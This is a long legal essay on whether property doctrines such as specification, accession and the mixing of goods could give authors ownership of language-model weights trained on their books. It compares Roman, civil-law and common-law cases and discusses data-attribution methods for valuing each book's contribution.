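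Suppose a neighbour takes a grower's grapes worth €1,000, puts in €900 of labour and makes wine worth €3,000. In Germany, the neighbour owns the wine because the processing added €2,000, twice the value of the grapes, but he owes the grower €1,000. In France, the grower can claim the wine by paying €900 for the labour, because that does not greatly exceed the value of the grapes. Both codes cover the grapes and the labour, but the remaining €1,100 goes to the neighbour in Germany and to the grower who claims the wine in France.

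A silver cup by a famous smith produces another pattern. The table compares it with the wine.

| Rule | Wine: grapes €1,000, labour €900, product €3,000 | Cup: silver €1,000, labour €6,000, product €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Justinian | Maker owns | Owner of the silver owns |
| German Civil Code | Maker owns and pays €1,000 | Smith owns and pays €1,000 |
| French Civil Code | Owner of the grapes can claim it for €900 | Smith can keep it for €1,000 |

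### Are the weights a new thing?

If we treat a text, for argument's sake, as a thing that its author owns as a grower owns grapes, the weights are something new by the usual signs. Van der Merwe finds hints in the Roman texts that a new name indicates a new thing, and Murillo Villar looks above all for a new economic and social function. Weights have a different name and different uses from the books used to train them.

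One might object that a developer makes nothing, because training runs automatically. A Scottish court considered a similar point about fish in *Kinloch Damph Ltd v Nordvik Salmon Farms Ltd* (1999). A supplier had sold one and a quarter million young salmon on credit, under a term that kept them its property until the buyer paid. The buyer fed them until they were thirty times their original size, then went into receivership owing more than £700,000. It argued that the adult salmon were a new thing, which it owned because it had made them. The supplier claimed ownership because the fish were worth more to it than a debt the buyer couldn't pay. Lord Macfadyen held that the fish were the same creatures throughout, because growth is a natural process that could have happened in the wild.

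Text, by contrast, does not turn into a language model if left alone. *Acquisition of living things by specification* approves of the decision but on a different ground, that a maker should own a living thing if he has altered its natural pattern of development. Training would easily pass such a test, whether or not it is automatic.

Gaius's example of threshing gives authors a better argument. He reasoned that threshing only uncovers grain that already exists, so the grain belongs to whoever owned the ears. If grammar, facts and turns of phrase were already in the books, perhaps the developer has only uncovered them too. The argument for a European database right in weights is close to this one, so a developer who used it would help authors rely on Gaius.

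Training a model is closer to pressing grapes than to threshing wheat. A grain of wheat is complete inside a single ear, but most of what a model learns comes from patterns across thousands of texts and is not complete in any one of them. Threshing is the better comparison for a memorised novel, because someone who gets Llama 3.1 70B to recite *Harry Potter* has uncovered J. K. Rowling's words and made nothing new. That comparison applies to ownership of the text that comes out, not ownership of the weights.

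### Can anyone turn them back?

Under Justinian's test, the maker owns a new product if it cannot be reduced to the materials it was made from. Melting a silver cup destroys the cup and gives back all the silver. Extracting text from a model leaves the model intact and recovers only part of its training data. Llama 3.1 70B was unchanged after reproducing *Harry Potter*, and it can reproduce very little of most other books. The materials for the weights are the whole training set, which no one can recover from them, so the developer owns the weights under this test.

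An author could reply that this takes the test too literally. The owner of the silver keeps the cup because the silver is still in it, and extraction is good evidence that her novel is still in the weights. This is a persuasive argument that something of hers survives, but a weak one for owning the file. The silver is the entire substance of the cup, while a novel of 100,000 tokens is about one part in 150 million of Llama 3's training text. If survival alone gave ownership, Rowling, George Orwell's estate and the owners of every other memorised book would all own the same file, and Richard Kadrey, whose *Sandman Slim* the model hardly retained, would own none of it.

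Wieacker's explanation leads to the same result for a different reason. A Roman owner had to show the judge which thing she was claiming. Rowling can prove that her text is in the model, but she can't point to the numbers that hold it.

### One book, half a million books

Developers usually supply some of the material themselves, such as sample conversations written by their staff. Under Justinian's rule, that would apparently make the developer the owner, however small its share of the material. In Germany the developer would not need to have contributed any material, because section 950 already favours a maker who adds enough value. In France contributing could leave it worse off, since article 572 might make the authors whose books it used co-owners of the weights.

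The codes differ most over value, and the price of a single book is misleading on this point. Suppose a developer trains a model on exactly the 482,460 works in the *Bartz* settlement. In this example, training costs $200 million and the resulting weights are worth $5 billion, both invented figures. The material is valued at the settlement's rough figure of $3,000 a work.

An author who sues alone contributed material worth $3,000 to a model that cost about $200 million to train. Under both the French and German codes, she loses her claim to the weights and receives $3,000. If all the rightsholders claim together, their material is worth about $1.45 billion, more than seven times the cost of training. A French court could then let them take the weights for the $200 million that training cost. A German court would find that training had added $3.55 billion in value and leave the weights with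 the developer, which would owe the rightsholders $1.45 billion.

The outcome depends on valuing each book at $3,000. The settlement paid that sum to end claims over pirated copies, and it is not a market price for training material. At $20 for an ordinary copy, the same books are worth less than $10 million, about a twentieth of the cost of training, and the developer wins in both countries. The French articles give little guidance on which price to use, and they don't settle whether half a million strangers may combine their contributions or whether money spent on chips and electricity counts as labour.

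Co-ownership under article 572 would give a different figure. If the developer also put in texts of its own worth $100 million, all the contributions would come to about $1.75 billion, of which the authors supplied 83 per cent. If an auction then raised $5 billion, each book's share would be about $8,600, nearly three times what a money claim would bring. A court would first have to accept that making the model had not wholly destroyed the texts, which is one of the article's conditions. That is plausible for memorised novels but doubtful for the rest of the training set.

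Section 951 rules out restoration, so an author could not use it to have her text removed from a model. The French articles would not automatically give her that right either. Article 576 entitles an owner to material of the same kind and quality, which would not help an author who still has her text.

### Developers who knew the files were pirated

Under the *Siete Partidas*, a maker acted in good faith if he believed the material was his own. Almost every developer would be in bad faith by that standard, because developers know they did not write the novels they train on. But the standard suits texts less well than grapes. Nobody may press another person's grapes without permission, whereas copyright law permits some uses of other people's works, and a developer may honestly think that training is one of them.

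A court applying the Scottish rule would therefore have to decide what the developer must have been honest about. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup treated the training and the pirated library separately. A company in that position might have believed it could lawfully train on books while knowing it had no right to the pirated files. *McDonald v Provan* suggests that knowledge about the files would count against the company, as knowledge that the vehicle was stolen would count against the welder. But the case does not show who would own the weights instead. The court did not need to award the whole vehicle to either side because it thought the welded halves could still be separated, whereas nobody can divide a model among the authors in that way.

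A different problem arises when other people later download the weights. Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model in good faith, trains it further on its own documents and earns almost nothing from the result. If a court treated the authors' texts like the oil in the lard case, the company would owe the full value of the texts regardless of its profit. Under the Scottish Law Commission's proposal, it would owe only its gain.

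German law gives less weight to the developer's knowledge. Under section 950, a developer whose training added enough value would own the weights even if it had knowingly taken every book from a pirate library, and the authors would have to sue it for money. A contract can change this result by affecting who counts as the maker, and German suppliers use processing clauses for that purpose.

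## Timber into hoops and corn into whisky: the American accession cases

Under Section 950, it does not matter whether a maker knew that the material belonged to someone else. It mattered a great deal to American judges applying accession, and a developer that knowingly trained on stolen books might have ended up with nothing in a nineteenth-century court. Most of the rule comes from four judgments decided between 1850 and 1882.

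### Barrel hoops from another man's trees

Justice Cooley gives the fullest discussion in *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871). According to the Michigan Supreme Court's case report, George Wetherbee had made 158,000 barrel hoops from black ash trees on other people's land. He had bought the timber from Thomas Sumner, who had owned the land jointly with George Green and whom Green had authorised to sell the timber. By the time of the sale, however, Sumner had signed over his half of the land to two creditors. Green and the creditors sued to recover the hoops themselves and won at trial.

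Wetherbee had offered to prove that the standing trees were worth only $25, while the evidence put the hoops at nearly $700. He also wanted to show that a summary of the land title, which he got from a local firm before he paid, still listed Sumner as an owner. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, and Cooley held that this was a mistake.

Cooley reasoned that if Wetherbee had acted honestly, taking the hoops from him would cost him twenty or thirty times the value of the trees and overpay the landowners by as much. In some older cases, ownership depended on whether anyone could still recognise the material by the senses. Cooley thought this a very poor test. Someone might trace a piece of wood into a church organ, yet nobody would give the organ to the owner of the wood. Under the same test, a person who turned another man's corn into malt could keep it after merely doubling its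 value.

Cooley preferred to compare values. In an organ, the labour is the principal thing, and the wood is like a beam built into another person's house. A hundredfold rise in value therefore mattered more to him than any chemical or mechanical change. The court ordered a new trial. If Wetherbee could prove his good faith and his figures, he would own the hoops, and the landowners could claim only damages for the trees.

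### Whisky from another man's corn

In the New York case, distillers made whisky from corn that belonged to a man named Wood. Wood's creditors seized the whisky to satisfy a judgment against him, and the distillers sued them for it. The creditors offered to prove that the distillers had known the corn was Wood's. The lower courts rejected this evidence because they held that corn made into whisky belonged to the maker, whether or not he had acted honestly.

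Judge Ruggles disagreed in *Silsbury & Calkins v. McCoon & Sherman* (1850). He found that none of the usual tests of identity fitted the accepted examples. If owners could reclaim only what they could recognise on sight, they could not reclaim a tool made from their iron, yet the old books said they could. If it were enough that most of the substance remained, bread would belong to the owner of the wheat, which it did not. Under Justinian's test, owners could reclaim a thing only if it could be turned back into its original material, but courts had given boards to the owner of the logs even though boards cannot be turned back into logs.

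Ruggles wrote that the lack of a settled test might cause trouble between an owner and an honest maker, but not between an owner and a thief. A person who knowingly takes another's goods gets no title to what he makes from them, however great the change. The owner need only prove that the product came from his material, and witnesses can do that by following it "from hand to hand through the process of transformation".

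Ruggles also showed that the lower courts' approach could treat a thief better than an innocent buyer. A thief who smelted stolen ore into iron would keep the iron and owe only the value of the ore, because ore and iron are different things. But if he stole finished iron and sold it to an innocent cutler who made knives from it, the cutler would lose the knives, because a smith can melt them back into iron.

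Ruggles presented the rule against thieves as settled Roman law, although scholars still debate whether it was. His American precedents were firmer. Earlier New York courts had let landowners recover for shingles and charcoal that trespassers had made from their trees, and charcoal, like whisky, cannot be turned back into its raw material. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial at which the creditors could present their evidence. The case also shows what ownership adds to a claim for damages against the distillers, because Wood's creditors could seize the whisky only if he owned it.

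Not all courts followed. Cooley noted in 1871 that the traditional English rule would have left the owner of the corn with damages, and he declined to choose between the two views because Wetherbee claimed to be honest. In *Union Naval Stores Co. v. United States* (1916), a dispute over turpentine and rosin from trees on government land, the U.S. Supreme Court took the stricter view. According to the syllabus, a person who knowingly takes another's property cannot acquire it by changing its form, raising its value or mixing it with his own.

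### Cordwood cut on the wrong side of a boundary

A party who had acted honestly could still lose, as John and Michael Hertin eventually did. In the winter of 1873–4 they mistook the boundary of Michael's land, cut firewood on a mining company's side of it, and piled the wood on the bank of Portage Lake. In spring the company took the wood and disposed of it. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's report, a cord (a standard stack of firewood) was worth $2.87½ at the lake, including $1.87½ for the Hertins' labour. The brothers asked to be paid for the labour, and a jury agreed.

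Cooley reversed the verdict in *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin* (1877). The standing trees had been worth about $1 a cord, so the work had not quite tripled their value. He wrote that where an owner can still trace her material into the product, the maker gains title only if the injustice of taking his work would be "so gross and palpable as to be apparent at the first blush". The hoops had met that standard, and he doubted that any case had gone further, but the cordwood did not meet it. The company might have wanted to leave its trees standing, for another use or in the hope of a better price.

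The Hertins therefore got neither the wood nor any wages. Cooley admitted that paying them would probably have done the company no harm, but he feared that a general rule requiring such payment would offer "a premium to heedlessness and blunders". A builder who renovated the wrong house by mistake could bill its owner, and people would have no reason to check whose property they were working on.

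### An innocent buyer

Justice Miller's opinion in *Wooden-ware Company v. United States* (1882) concerned a buyer who had neither taken the material nor worked on it. Native Americans had knowingly cut 242 cords of ash without permission on the Oneida reservation in Wisconsin, which the court treated as public land. They hauled the timber to Depere and sold it to a manufacturer that did not know it had been cut unlawfully. The timber was worth 25 cents a cord ($60.71 in all) where it was felled and $3.50 a cord (about $850) in Depere. The government sued the manufacturer for the timber's value, and the parties disputed which of these amounts it owed.

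The court made the buyer pay $850. The sellers could not have deducted the value of their labour if the government had sued them, so they had no such right to pass on to a buyer. Miller also worried about the public forests, because the government could not fence and watch all of its land as a private owner can. He thought a discount for buyers would give thieves a safe market.

Miller set out the damages for each of these situations in his opinion. A deliberate taker owes the full value of the improved goods, with no deduction for his work. An honest taker owes that value minus whatever he added. An innocent buyer from a deliberate taker owes what the goods were worth when he bought them, though Miller suggested he might get credit for improvements he made afterwards.

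| Case | Value before | Value after | Increase | State of mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wetherbee* | $25 | Nearly $700 | 28 times | Maker believed he had permission, if he could prove it | Maker keeps the hoops and pays for the trees |
| *Silsbury* | Not in dispute | Not in dispute | Irrelevant | Maker knew the corn was Wood's, if the creditors could prove it | Owner of the corn owns the whisky |
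| *Isle Royale* | About $1 a cord | $2.87½ a cord | 2.9 times | Maker mistook the boundary | Owner keeps the wood and pays nothing for labour |
| *Woodenware* | $60.71 | $850 | 14 times | Takers knew, buyer did not | Buyer pays $850 |

A court following these judgments would first ask whether the goods are still the same thing. If they plainly are, like timber carted to town, they remain the owner's. If they have become something else, the court would ask whether the maker was honest. A maker who knew the material belonged to someone else gets nothing under *Silsbury*, though some states were more lenient. Under Ruggles's version of the rule, an honest maker would then keep the goods, but in Michigan he must also show that the value of his work far exceeded that of the material. A 28-fold increase in value was enough and a 2.9-fold increase was not, but neither case settled where the line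 falls between them. The court would then decide how much is owed. On the figures in *Wetherbee*, an honest maker would keep the hoops and pay $25, whereas a deliberate taker who had already sold them would owe nearly $700.

### Three developers

We can apply the rule to three hypothetical developers, again treating texts as if they were goods. Each spends $200 million training a model on the 482,460 books from the earlier example, and each model's weights are worth $5 billion.

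A developer that licensed every book faces the least risk. Crouch (2026), in *Property Rights Based on Possession, Including Intellectual Property, and General Intangibles*, points out that someone who builds a machine from steel and copper she bought needs no special doctrine to own it, because she already owned the materials. A licensed developer's position is slightly different because the publishers keep their copyrights and only permit a use. The end of Cooley's opinion in *Wetherbee* fits that position better. He held that permission to cut trees, however informal, protects whatever the cutter does before the landowner withdraws it. By that reasoning, a publisher that ended a licence after training could object to the next training run but not to the finished weights.

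A publisher that wants more control has to bargain for it. The developer could license books from a data broker without knowing that the broker had no right to offer them. It would then be in Wetherbee's position, and proof that it had checked the broker's rights would help it as the title summary helped him.

The second developer collected the books from the internet without permission because it believed that training on them was lawful. If it was right, it did nothing wrong and the accession rules don't apply. If it was wrong, its honesty is harder to classify than Wetherbee's. Wetherbee was mistaken about who owned some land, and the Hertins about where a boundary ran. The developer knew that other people had written the books but was mistaken about copyright law.

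*Union Naval Stores* weakens the case of a developer who believed that training was fair use. A man had tapped trees for turpentine on land he was still acquiring as a homestead. He knew all the facts, and the court held that ignorance of the law did not excuse him, so he counted as a deliberate trespasser. In *Isle Royale*, too, Cooley spoke only of accidents and mistakes of fact. His wording in *Wetherbee* was broader and covered anyone who took property "in reliance upon a supposed right, without intention to commit wrong". A court might well apply that wording to a developer who trained a model in 2023 or 2024, when American judges had barely begun to consider whether training is fair use. The law on tapping homestead trees was clearer, since the tapping had been an actionable wrong even before Congress made it a crime in 1906. Still, a developer could not count on a court following *Wetherbee*.

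If the court did accept that the developer had acted honestly, the result in Michigan would depend on the price assigned to each book. At $3,000 a work, the books are worth $1.45 billion and the weights about 3.5 times as much, a ratio much closer to that for the cordwood than to that for the hoops. The authors could then claim the weights and, under *Isle Royale*, would owe nothing for the $200 million of training. A French court would make them pay for the labour. At $20 a copy, the weights are worth more than 500 times the books, and the developer would keep them and pay less than $10 million. Cooley's other reason for siding with the mining company is weaker here, because the authors still have their novels, whereas the company had lost its standing trees.

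The third developer knowingly used pirated copies. If a court separated the training from the pirated library, as Judge Alsup did in *Bartz*, it might find nothing wrong with how the developer made its weights. If it instead treated the whole process as one deliberate taking, it would follow *Silsbury*, and the authors would own the weights however much value the training had added.

*Silsbury* would be especially useful to authors because of how Ruggles let owners prove their case. Wood's creditors did not have to recover his corn from the whisky, which was impossible. They needed only evidence of what had gone into the still. For a model, the equivalent evidence is the developer's own records of its training data. On this basis, Richard Kadrey, whose novel Llama barely retained, would have as good a claim to the weights as J. K. Rowling, because ownership would not depend on whether a book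 was memorised.

### A firm that downloads the weights

Suppose the third developer sells a copy of its weights for $2 million to a small software company that knows nothing about the piracy. The company trains the model further on its own documents, and its copy is then worth $5 million. Under *Woodenware*, the company would owe the authors $2 million on top of the price it already paid. If the court followed Miller's suggestion, the company would get credit for the $3 million it added.

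Ruggles would have treated the company more harshly. He wrote that as long as goods keep their original form, their owner can reclaim them even from an innocent buyer who has multiplied their value a hundredfold. Some further training changes a model's weights somewhat but not its structure, so a court could easily regard the model as the same goods. The company might then lose its own work as well.

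A buyer would owe much less if the developer had been honest. Miller held that someone who buys from an honest taker can never owe more than the seller would have. The buyer could then deduct both the developer's work and its own from the value of the weights.

Downloading a model for free does not avoid the problem, because Miller measured damages by what the goods were worth, not what the buyer paid. That measure gives strange results for open-weight models because every download creates another copy, whereas the government could recover the value of the single pile of Wisconsin timber only once. If six million people downloaded a model within a month, as happened with one version of Llama 3, and each copy was worth even $1,000, they would together owe $6 billion for one act of piracy. A court could hardly apply the *Woodenware* measure to each of them without limiting the total.

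Miller's argument about forests still applies fairly well. An author cannot watch every company that collects text, just as the government could not watch every tree, and a free market in the resulting weights makes piracy more worthwhile. A buyer's innocence may also be hard to prove. A company that downloads a model after newspapers report a piracy suit against its developer looks more like the buyer in *Union Naval Stores*, who knew about the trespass and got no credit for the trespasser's work.

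### Millions of sources

All four cases concern one main material from one owner or one tract of land. In the whisky case, the corn came from Wood, so once the court had decided against the distillers, only he could own the whisky. With a model, every rightsholder in the training data is a possible owner, and each supplied very little of the data.

The usual theory of accession also assumes that one source stands out. *Accession and Original Ownership*, a 2009 paper by the Columbia law professor Thomas Merrill, describes accession as a general way of assigning new things, giving each to the owner of the existing property most prominently connected to it. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and a crop to the owner of the soil. The main alternative is first possession, under which a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. Under both rules, a new thing has a single owner whom outsiders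 can easily identify. Merrill considers accession generally more efficient where property rights are secure, partly because it requires no act of capture.

Merrill's examples of accession include rights in adaptations of copyrighted works, and *The Accession Insight and Patent Infringement Remedies* draws on accession to improve patent law, so the idea extends beyond animals and timber. But it is hard to say which property is most prominently connected to a set of weights. A novel among hundreds of thousands of others is less prominent than Cooley's beam, which stopped being separately owned because it was insignificant beside the house. All the texts together are more significant than the beam, since there would be no model without them, but the same is true of the developer's software and computers.

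Fagan bases his account of who owns AI systems on Merrill's theory and leaves training data aside. In his main example, a company called Parent creates an AI system, which sets up a business and earns money from medical software. Fagan compares this with mixed goods, where the owner of the more valuable contribution takes the whole. He awards the entire business to Parent because the system could do nothing without Parent's original work, and because receiving only a share would weaken Parent's incentive to invest.

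Authors could use the argument about dependence, because a model could do nothing without text. But the argument works only for authors as a group, so it doesn't identify a single author who should own the weights under a rule that gives everything to one owner. The argument about investment favours the developer, which would spend less on training if it expected to lose the weights. Fagan would usually assign a system that nobody can trace to a creator to the first person who takes control of it. If a court treated weights with no traceable source the same way, the developer would also get them.

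Smith (2007), in *Intellectual Property as Property*, offers a better explanation of why contributions to a model are so hard to separate. When two people move a piano, each makes the other's effort more productive, and nobody can tell from the result how much each of them did. Training is similar because the effect of each batch of text depends on all the batches before it. Smith argues that in such cases it can be cheaper to treat the whole as one asset than to measure each contribution. He considers the right size of the asset an empirical question, and his argument does not show that the developer should own the asset or that the contributors should go unpaid.

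Accession also tends to reward people who already own things. *Principles of First Title* (Herstein 2010) summarises Merrill's own concerns that it favours luck over desert and makes the rich richer, and adds an example from Karl Marx. German peasants had by custom gathered fallen branches from other people's land. When a nineteenth-century reform gave the branches to the landowners, gathering them became theft, and according to Herstein five-sixths of all prosecutions in Prussia came to concern wood. A court that suddenly gave authors ownership of models trained on public web pages would make a similar change. The companies that gather most of this text are much richer than the peasants were, but the new rule would also apply to a student who had trained a small model on the same pages.

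The most practical precedent for a model with many sources may be *Union Naval Stores*. The government recovered only for the turpentine and rosin that the jury traced to its own trees, and a reasonably certain estimate of the amount was enough. Suppose pirated books made up a twentieth of a model's training text. Nobody could pick out the part of the weights that came from them, and they need not have contributed a twentieth of the model's value. A court could still award the authors a one-twentieth share of the whole, much as courts have long divided mixed grain or oil among its owners.

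## Oil mixed in a ship's tanks: shares in a mixture

Under an older English rule, a person who wrongfully mixed his goods with someone else's lost all of his goods instead of getting a share of the mixture. Chief Justice Bovill said in 1868 that this rule was long settled. Lord Moulton reasoned in 1913 that the innocent owner has a right to possess her own goods, so she may keep the wrongdoer's too if she cannot possess hers without them.

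The court departed from the rule in *Indian Oil Corporation v Greenstone Shipping SA* (1987), known as *The Ypatianna* after the ship. The ship carried crude oil to India in tanks that already held some of the shipowner's oil, left over from earlier voyages. The two mixed, and the receivers of the cargo claimed everything the ship could pump ashore. It was unclear whether the shippers had agreed to the mixing, so Mr Justice Staughton assumed that they had not.

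Even on that assumption, he refused to give the receivers the shipowner's oil. No earlier decision bound him, and he chose "the rule which justice requires". Under that rule, if a wrongdoer mixes his goods with someone else's similar goods and nobody can in practice separate them, the two people own the mixture in common. The innocent owner may take out as much as was hers, with any doubt about the quantity counting in her favour. She can also claim damages for any other loss, such as a fall in quality.

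Suppose a ship's tanks hold 100,000 barrels, and the shipowner can prove only that between 5,000 and 10,000 were its own. The receivers take 95,000, whereas under the old rule they would have taken all 100,000.

Staughton left open what happens when the goods differ in kind. Mr Justice Moore-Bick addressed this in *Glencore v Metro* (2000), reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Proprietary Remedies*. Metro Trading, which stored and blended oil in Fujairah, had become insolvent, so its suppliers wanted to own the oil that was left. Moore-Bick held that when different grades are wrongfully blended, the contributors also own the blend in common, even if it is a new product. Their shares should reflect the value of the oil they contributed as well as its quantity. If one supplier contributed 100 barrels worth $80 each and another contributed 100 worth $40 each, the first would own two-thirds of the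 blend.

### Wine, grain and cake

Roman law had treated liquids and grain differently. Under Justinian's *Institutes*, when two people's wine is mixed, they own the mixture in common, whether they agreed to the mixing or it happened by accident. The same rule applies when mixing produces a new substance, such as electrum, an alloy of gold and silver. Grain becomes common property only if both owners agree to the mixing. Otherwise each owner keeps his own grain, just as he would keep his own sheep if two flocks ran together. If one man keeps the whole heap, the other can sue for his part, and the judge assesses the quality of each man's grain (its value, in Scott's 1932 translation).

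A trained model is more like mixed wine than mixed grain, since no one can pick out the weights that came from one book. But Justinian's examples of shared liquids involve consent or accident, whereas developers mix texts on purpose and often without permission. A developer who added its own text could also rely on the rule that someone who makes mead with their own wine owns the mead.

In American commercial law, a lender with a security interest has the right to take particular goods if the borrower doesn't pay. Under section 9-336 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Commingled Goods* (2014), if those goods lose their identity in a "product or mass", as flour does in a cake, the lender's right passes to the product.

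A comment on the section, published by the Maine Legislature, gives the example of a baker who borrows from one lender against $300 of eggs and from another against $500 of flour, then turns them into cakes worth $1,000. The lenders share that value in the ratio 3:5, which gives $375 to the first and $625 to the second, except that neither can take more than it is owed. The $200 of value added by the baker's work does not affect the ratio. The section covers only physical goods, so an author could not use it against a developer, but it shows that a legal system can divide the value of a product even when its ingredients cannot be separated.

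### Eight dollars for a book

A large number of owners does not by itself prevent shared ownership of a mixture. American farmers have long stored grain in shared silos, and each owns a share that changes as people add and remove grain. Drawing on the American cases, Moore-Bick required a claimant to show that it had contributed to the mixture and how much, but not where its own oil had gone. For a model, a claimant could use the developer's count of training tokens to show both.

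Take a book of 120,000 tokens in a training set of 15 trillion, and suppose the finished model is worth $1 billion:

120,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 × $1,000,000,000 = $8

The settlement with Anthropic paid about $3,000 a work. A work's share by volume would be worth that much only if the model were worth $375 billion. If all 482,460 works in the settlement were this long, they would make up about 0.4 per cent of the training set, and their owners' shares would total less than $4 million.

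Moore-Bick's rule on value could raise the share. If a court considered a token from an edited book ten times as valuable as an average token from the web, the author would get roughly $80. If the book appeared in the training set a hundred times, the author would get $800 on volume alone. But the calculation gives the developer nothing for its engineers and computers. In *Glencore*, Moore-Bick thought the result would probably be different if a new product consisted substantially of the wrongdoer's own work or materials. If a court gave the developer half the model on that ground, the author's $8 would become $4.

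Resolving doubts against the mixer would help authors less than it helped the receivers in *The Ypatianna*. A developer that had lost its records might have to accept a low estimate of how much of the text it wrote itself. But almost all the remaining text belongs to other outsiders, and innocent contributors must be treated equally, so an author could not increase her share at their expense just because the developer had kept poor records.

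### Removing a book and training again

Volume is a crude measure of what a text contributes to a model. A million repetitive product listings may teach a model less than one good textbook. Data attribution researchers try to measure how much particular training items affect a model. The obvious method is to remove an item, retrain and compare the two models.

This is impractical for a large model. In the earlier example, training cost $200 million, and the developer would have to spend that again to check one author's share. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), which argues for paying the people who write training text, accepts that valuing every item this way is generally infeasible.

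Retraining also gives unstable answers. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and batch order are random. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested facts chosen because one model knew them. A second model, retrained with nothing removed, could answer only about 86 per cent of them. Removing every document marked as evidence for 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only another 9 points, and the documents that mattered were largely not the marked ones.

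In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of single documents on a real training run. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer had published the data and their order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and put one from each pair, chosen by coin toss, into the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the original, which was trained on the same data apart from these substitutions.

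One appearance in training made the tokens of a previously unseen document about 2 per cent more probable on average. The effect varied so much that a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unused documents identified only 3.8 per cent of the used ones. Groups of documents were much easier to detect, and thirteen pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of showing that training had included a collection. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of appearances, at least for scientific papers that appeared up to 32 times.

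Papers from the arXiv repository that the coin toss excluded, or that were never part of it, also became about 4 per cent more probable, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Including a paper added only about 2 per cent more. Most of the model's gain on a typical paper therefore came from other people's papers, so even a perfect measurement of that gain would not show how much the paper's own author had contributed.

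### Influence functions

Influence functions are a way to estimate the effect of removing an item without training again. *Market Design for AI* (2026) traces their use in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. An influence function takes the slopes of the error, which training uses to adjust the weights, and compares those for a training item with those for an output that someone wants to explain:

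influence = (slopes for the output) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (slopes for the training item)

If both sets of slopes would push the weights in the same direction, the training item probably helped to produce the output. The curvature term corrects for how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. The mathematics assumes that training has reached a point of minimum error, which large models rarely reach. The exact curvature of a large model is also too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

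In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three influence-function approximations on small models. They removed the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact, retrained to see what the model could no longer do, and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For one pattern, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained that pattern. For words such as "himself", the best result was 30 per cent, while a keyword search scored 100 per cent. For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, the best result was 26 per cent.

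Many of the other sentences were less directly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts linking two names, such as Paris and France, one of the methods mostly selected sentences that mentioned only one of the names. A royalty system would have to decide whether to pay the author who stated the fact or the many who only mentioned Paris. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation.

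The order of the training data can also change a score. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the same item received a high influence score when the model was trained on it early and a much lower one when it came later. If payments were based on these scores, two novelists with equally useful books could receive different amounts because of a random shuffle.

The computing resources needed are falling, though mostly for the scoring itself. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, applied influence functions to a 70-billion-weight model and 3.8 million examples from its later training. Across their tests, they used up to twenty times less storage than an earlier method. Checking the scores still takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) needed about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to validate its results by retraining.

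### Shapley values

Two sources may each be replaceable even though the model's value depends on having one of them. Suppose a model trained on either of two news agencies' archives is worth $60 million, and the other archive adds nothing because both agencies report the same events. A novelist's books add $10 million to any model. If all three contributions are the same length, the measures divide the $70 million as follows.

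| Source | By volume | By removal and retraining | By Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agency | $23.3 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Second agency | $23.3 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Novelist | $23.3 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $70 million | $10 million | $70 million |

A source's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average amount it adds across every order in which the sources could join. The first agency adds $60 million when it joins before the second and nothing when it joins after, so it receives $30 million. Equal contributors get equal amounts, sources that never add anything get nothing, and the payments always add up to the total.

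An exact calculation requires training a model on each possible combination of sources and measuring its value. Three sources have eight combinations, while for 482,460 books the number of combinations has about 145,000 digits. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead samples 64 random orders of the sources and uses small substitute models, but without further shortcuts, that many books would still require about 31 million training runs. *Content ARCs* (2025) concludes that such methods do not scale to the billions of items in commercial training sets, which holds back royalty schemes.

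Treating each publisher as one source would make the calculation smaller, but publishers could then manipulate it. If the first agency split its archive between two subsidiaries, either of which could supply the same news, three companies would share the $60 million and the agency would collect $40 million. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) identifies this weakness and proposes a correction. Adding up scores for single documents is not a safe substitute for scoring them as a group, because the sum does not equal the group's effect (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, 2026).

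If shares in the $1 billion model followed influence, the $8 book could be worth much more or almost nothing. Suppose requests about a famous novel generate one hundred-thousandth of the model's value, and the novel accounts for a tenth of the influence on those answers. Its share would be $1,000, while a forgotten thriller of the same length might earn a few cents. If influence were measured by removing a book and retraining the model, even the famous novel could earn very little, because the model would still learn much of the same material from reviews, quotations and fan sites.

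Payment by influence is more practical when a system looks up works as it answers, because it draws on far fewer sources. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, pays publishers by estimated Shapley value when agents use their work. These payments are for use and do not settle who owns any weights.

### Taking out a share

A co-owner of mixed oil can pump out her barrels and sell them, and what remains in the tank is still oil. Under the same rule, the owner of the 120,000-token book would be entitled to eight billionths of a model. If the model had 70 billion weights, her share would be 560 of them, which could not generate a sentence and would not contain her book. The developer also could not reliably return her text by making the model unlearn it.

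Moore-Bick limited common ownership of a wrongful blend to things that people can divide without destroying them. His example of an indivisible thing was the fur coat in *Jones v De Marchant* (1916). A husband took eighteen beaver skins from his wife, added four of his own and had a coat made for his mistress. The wife got the whole coat. A model is as indivisible as the coat, but the wife owned most of the skins and no author supplied more than a tiny fraction of the text. Only the rightsholders as a group could make a comparable claim against a developer that took their books unlawfully, and they would then have to share the model among themselves.

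They could divide the money it earned, as the baker's lenders divide the value of the cakes. Each author would then receive about as much as she would from a money claim, but a true owner would also be protected if the developer became insolvent, which is the protection Metro's suppliers hoped for.

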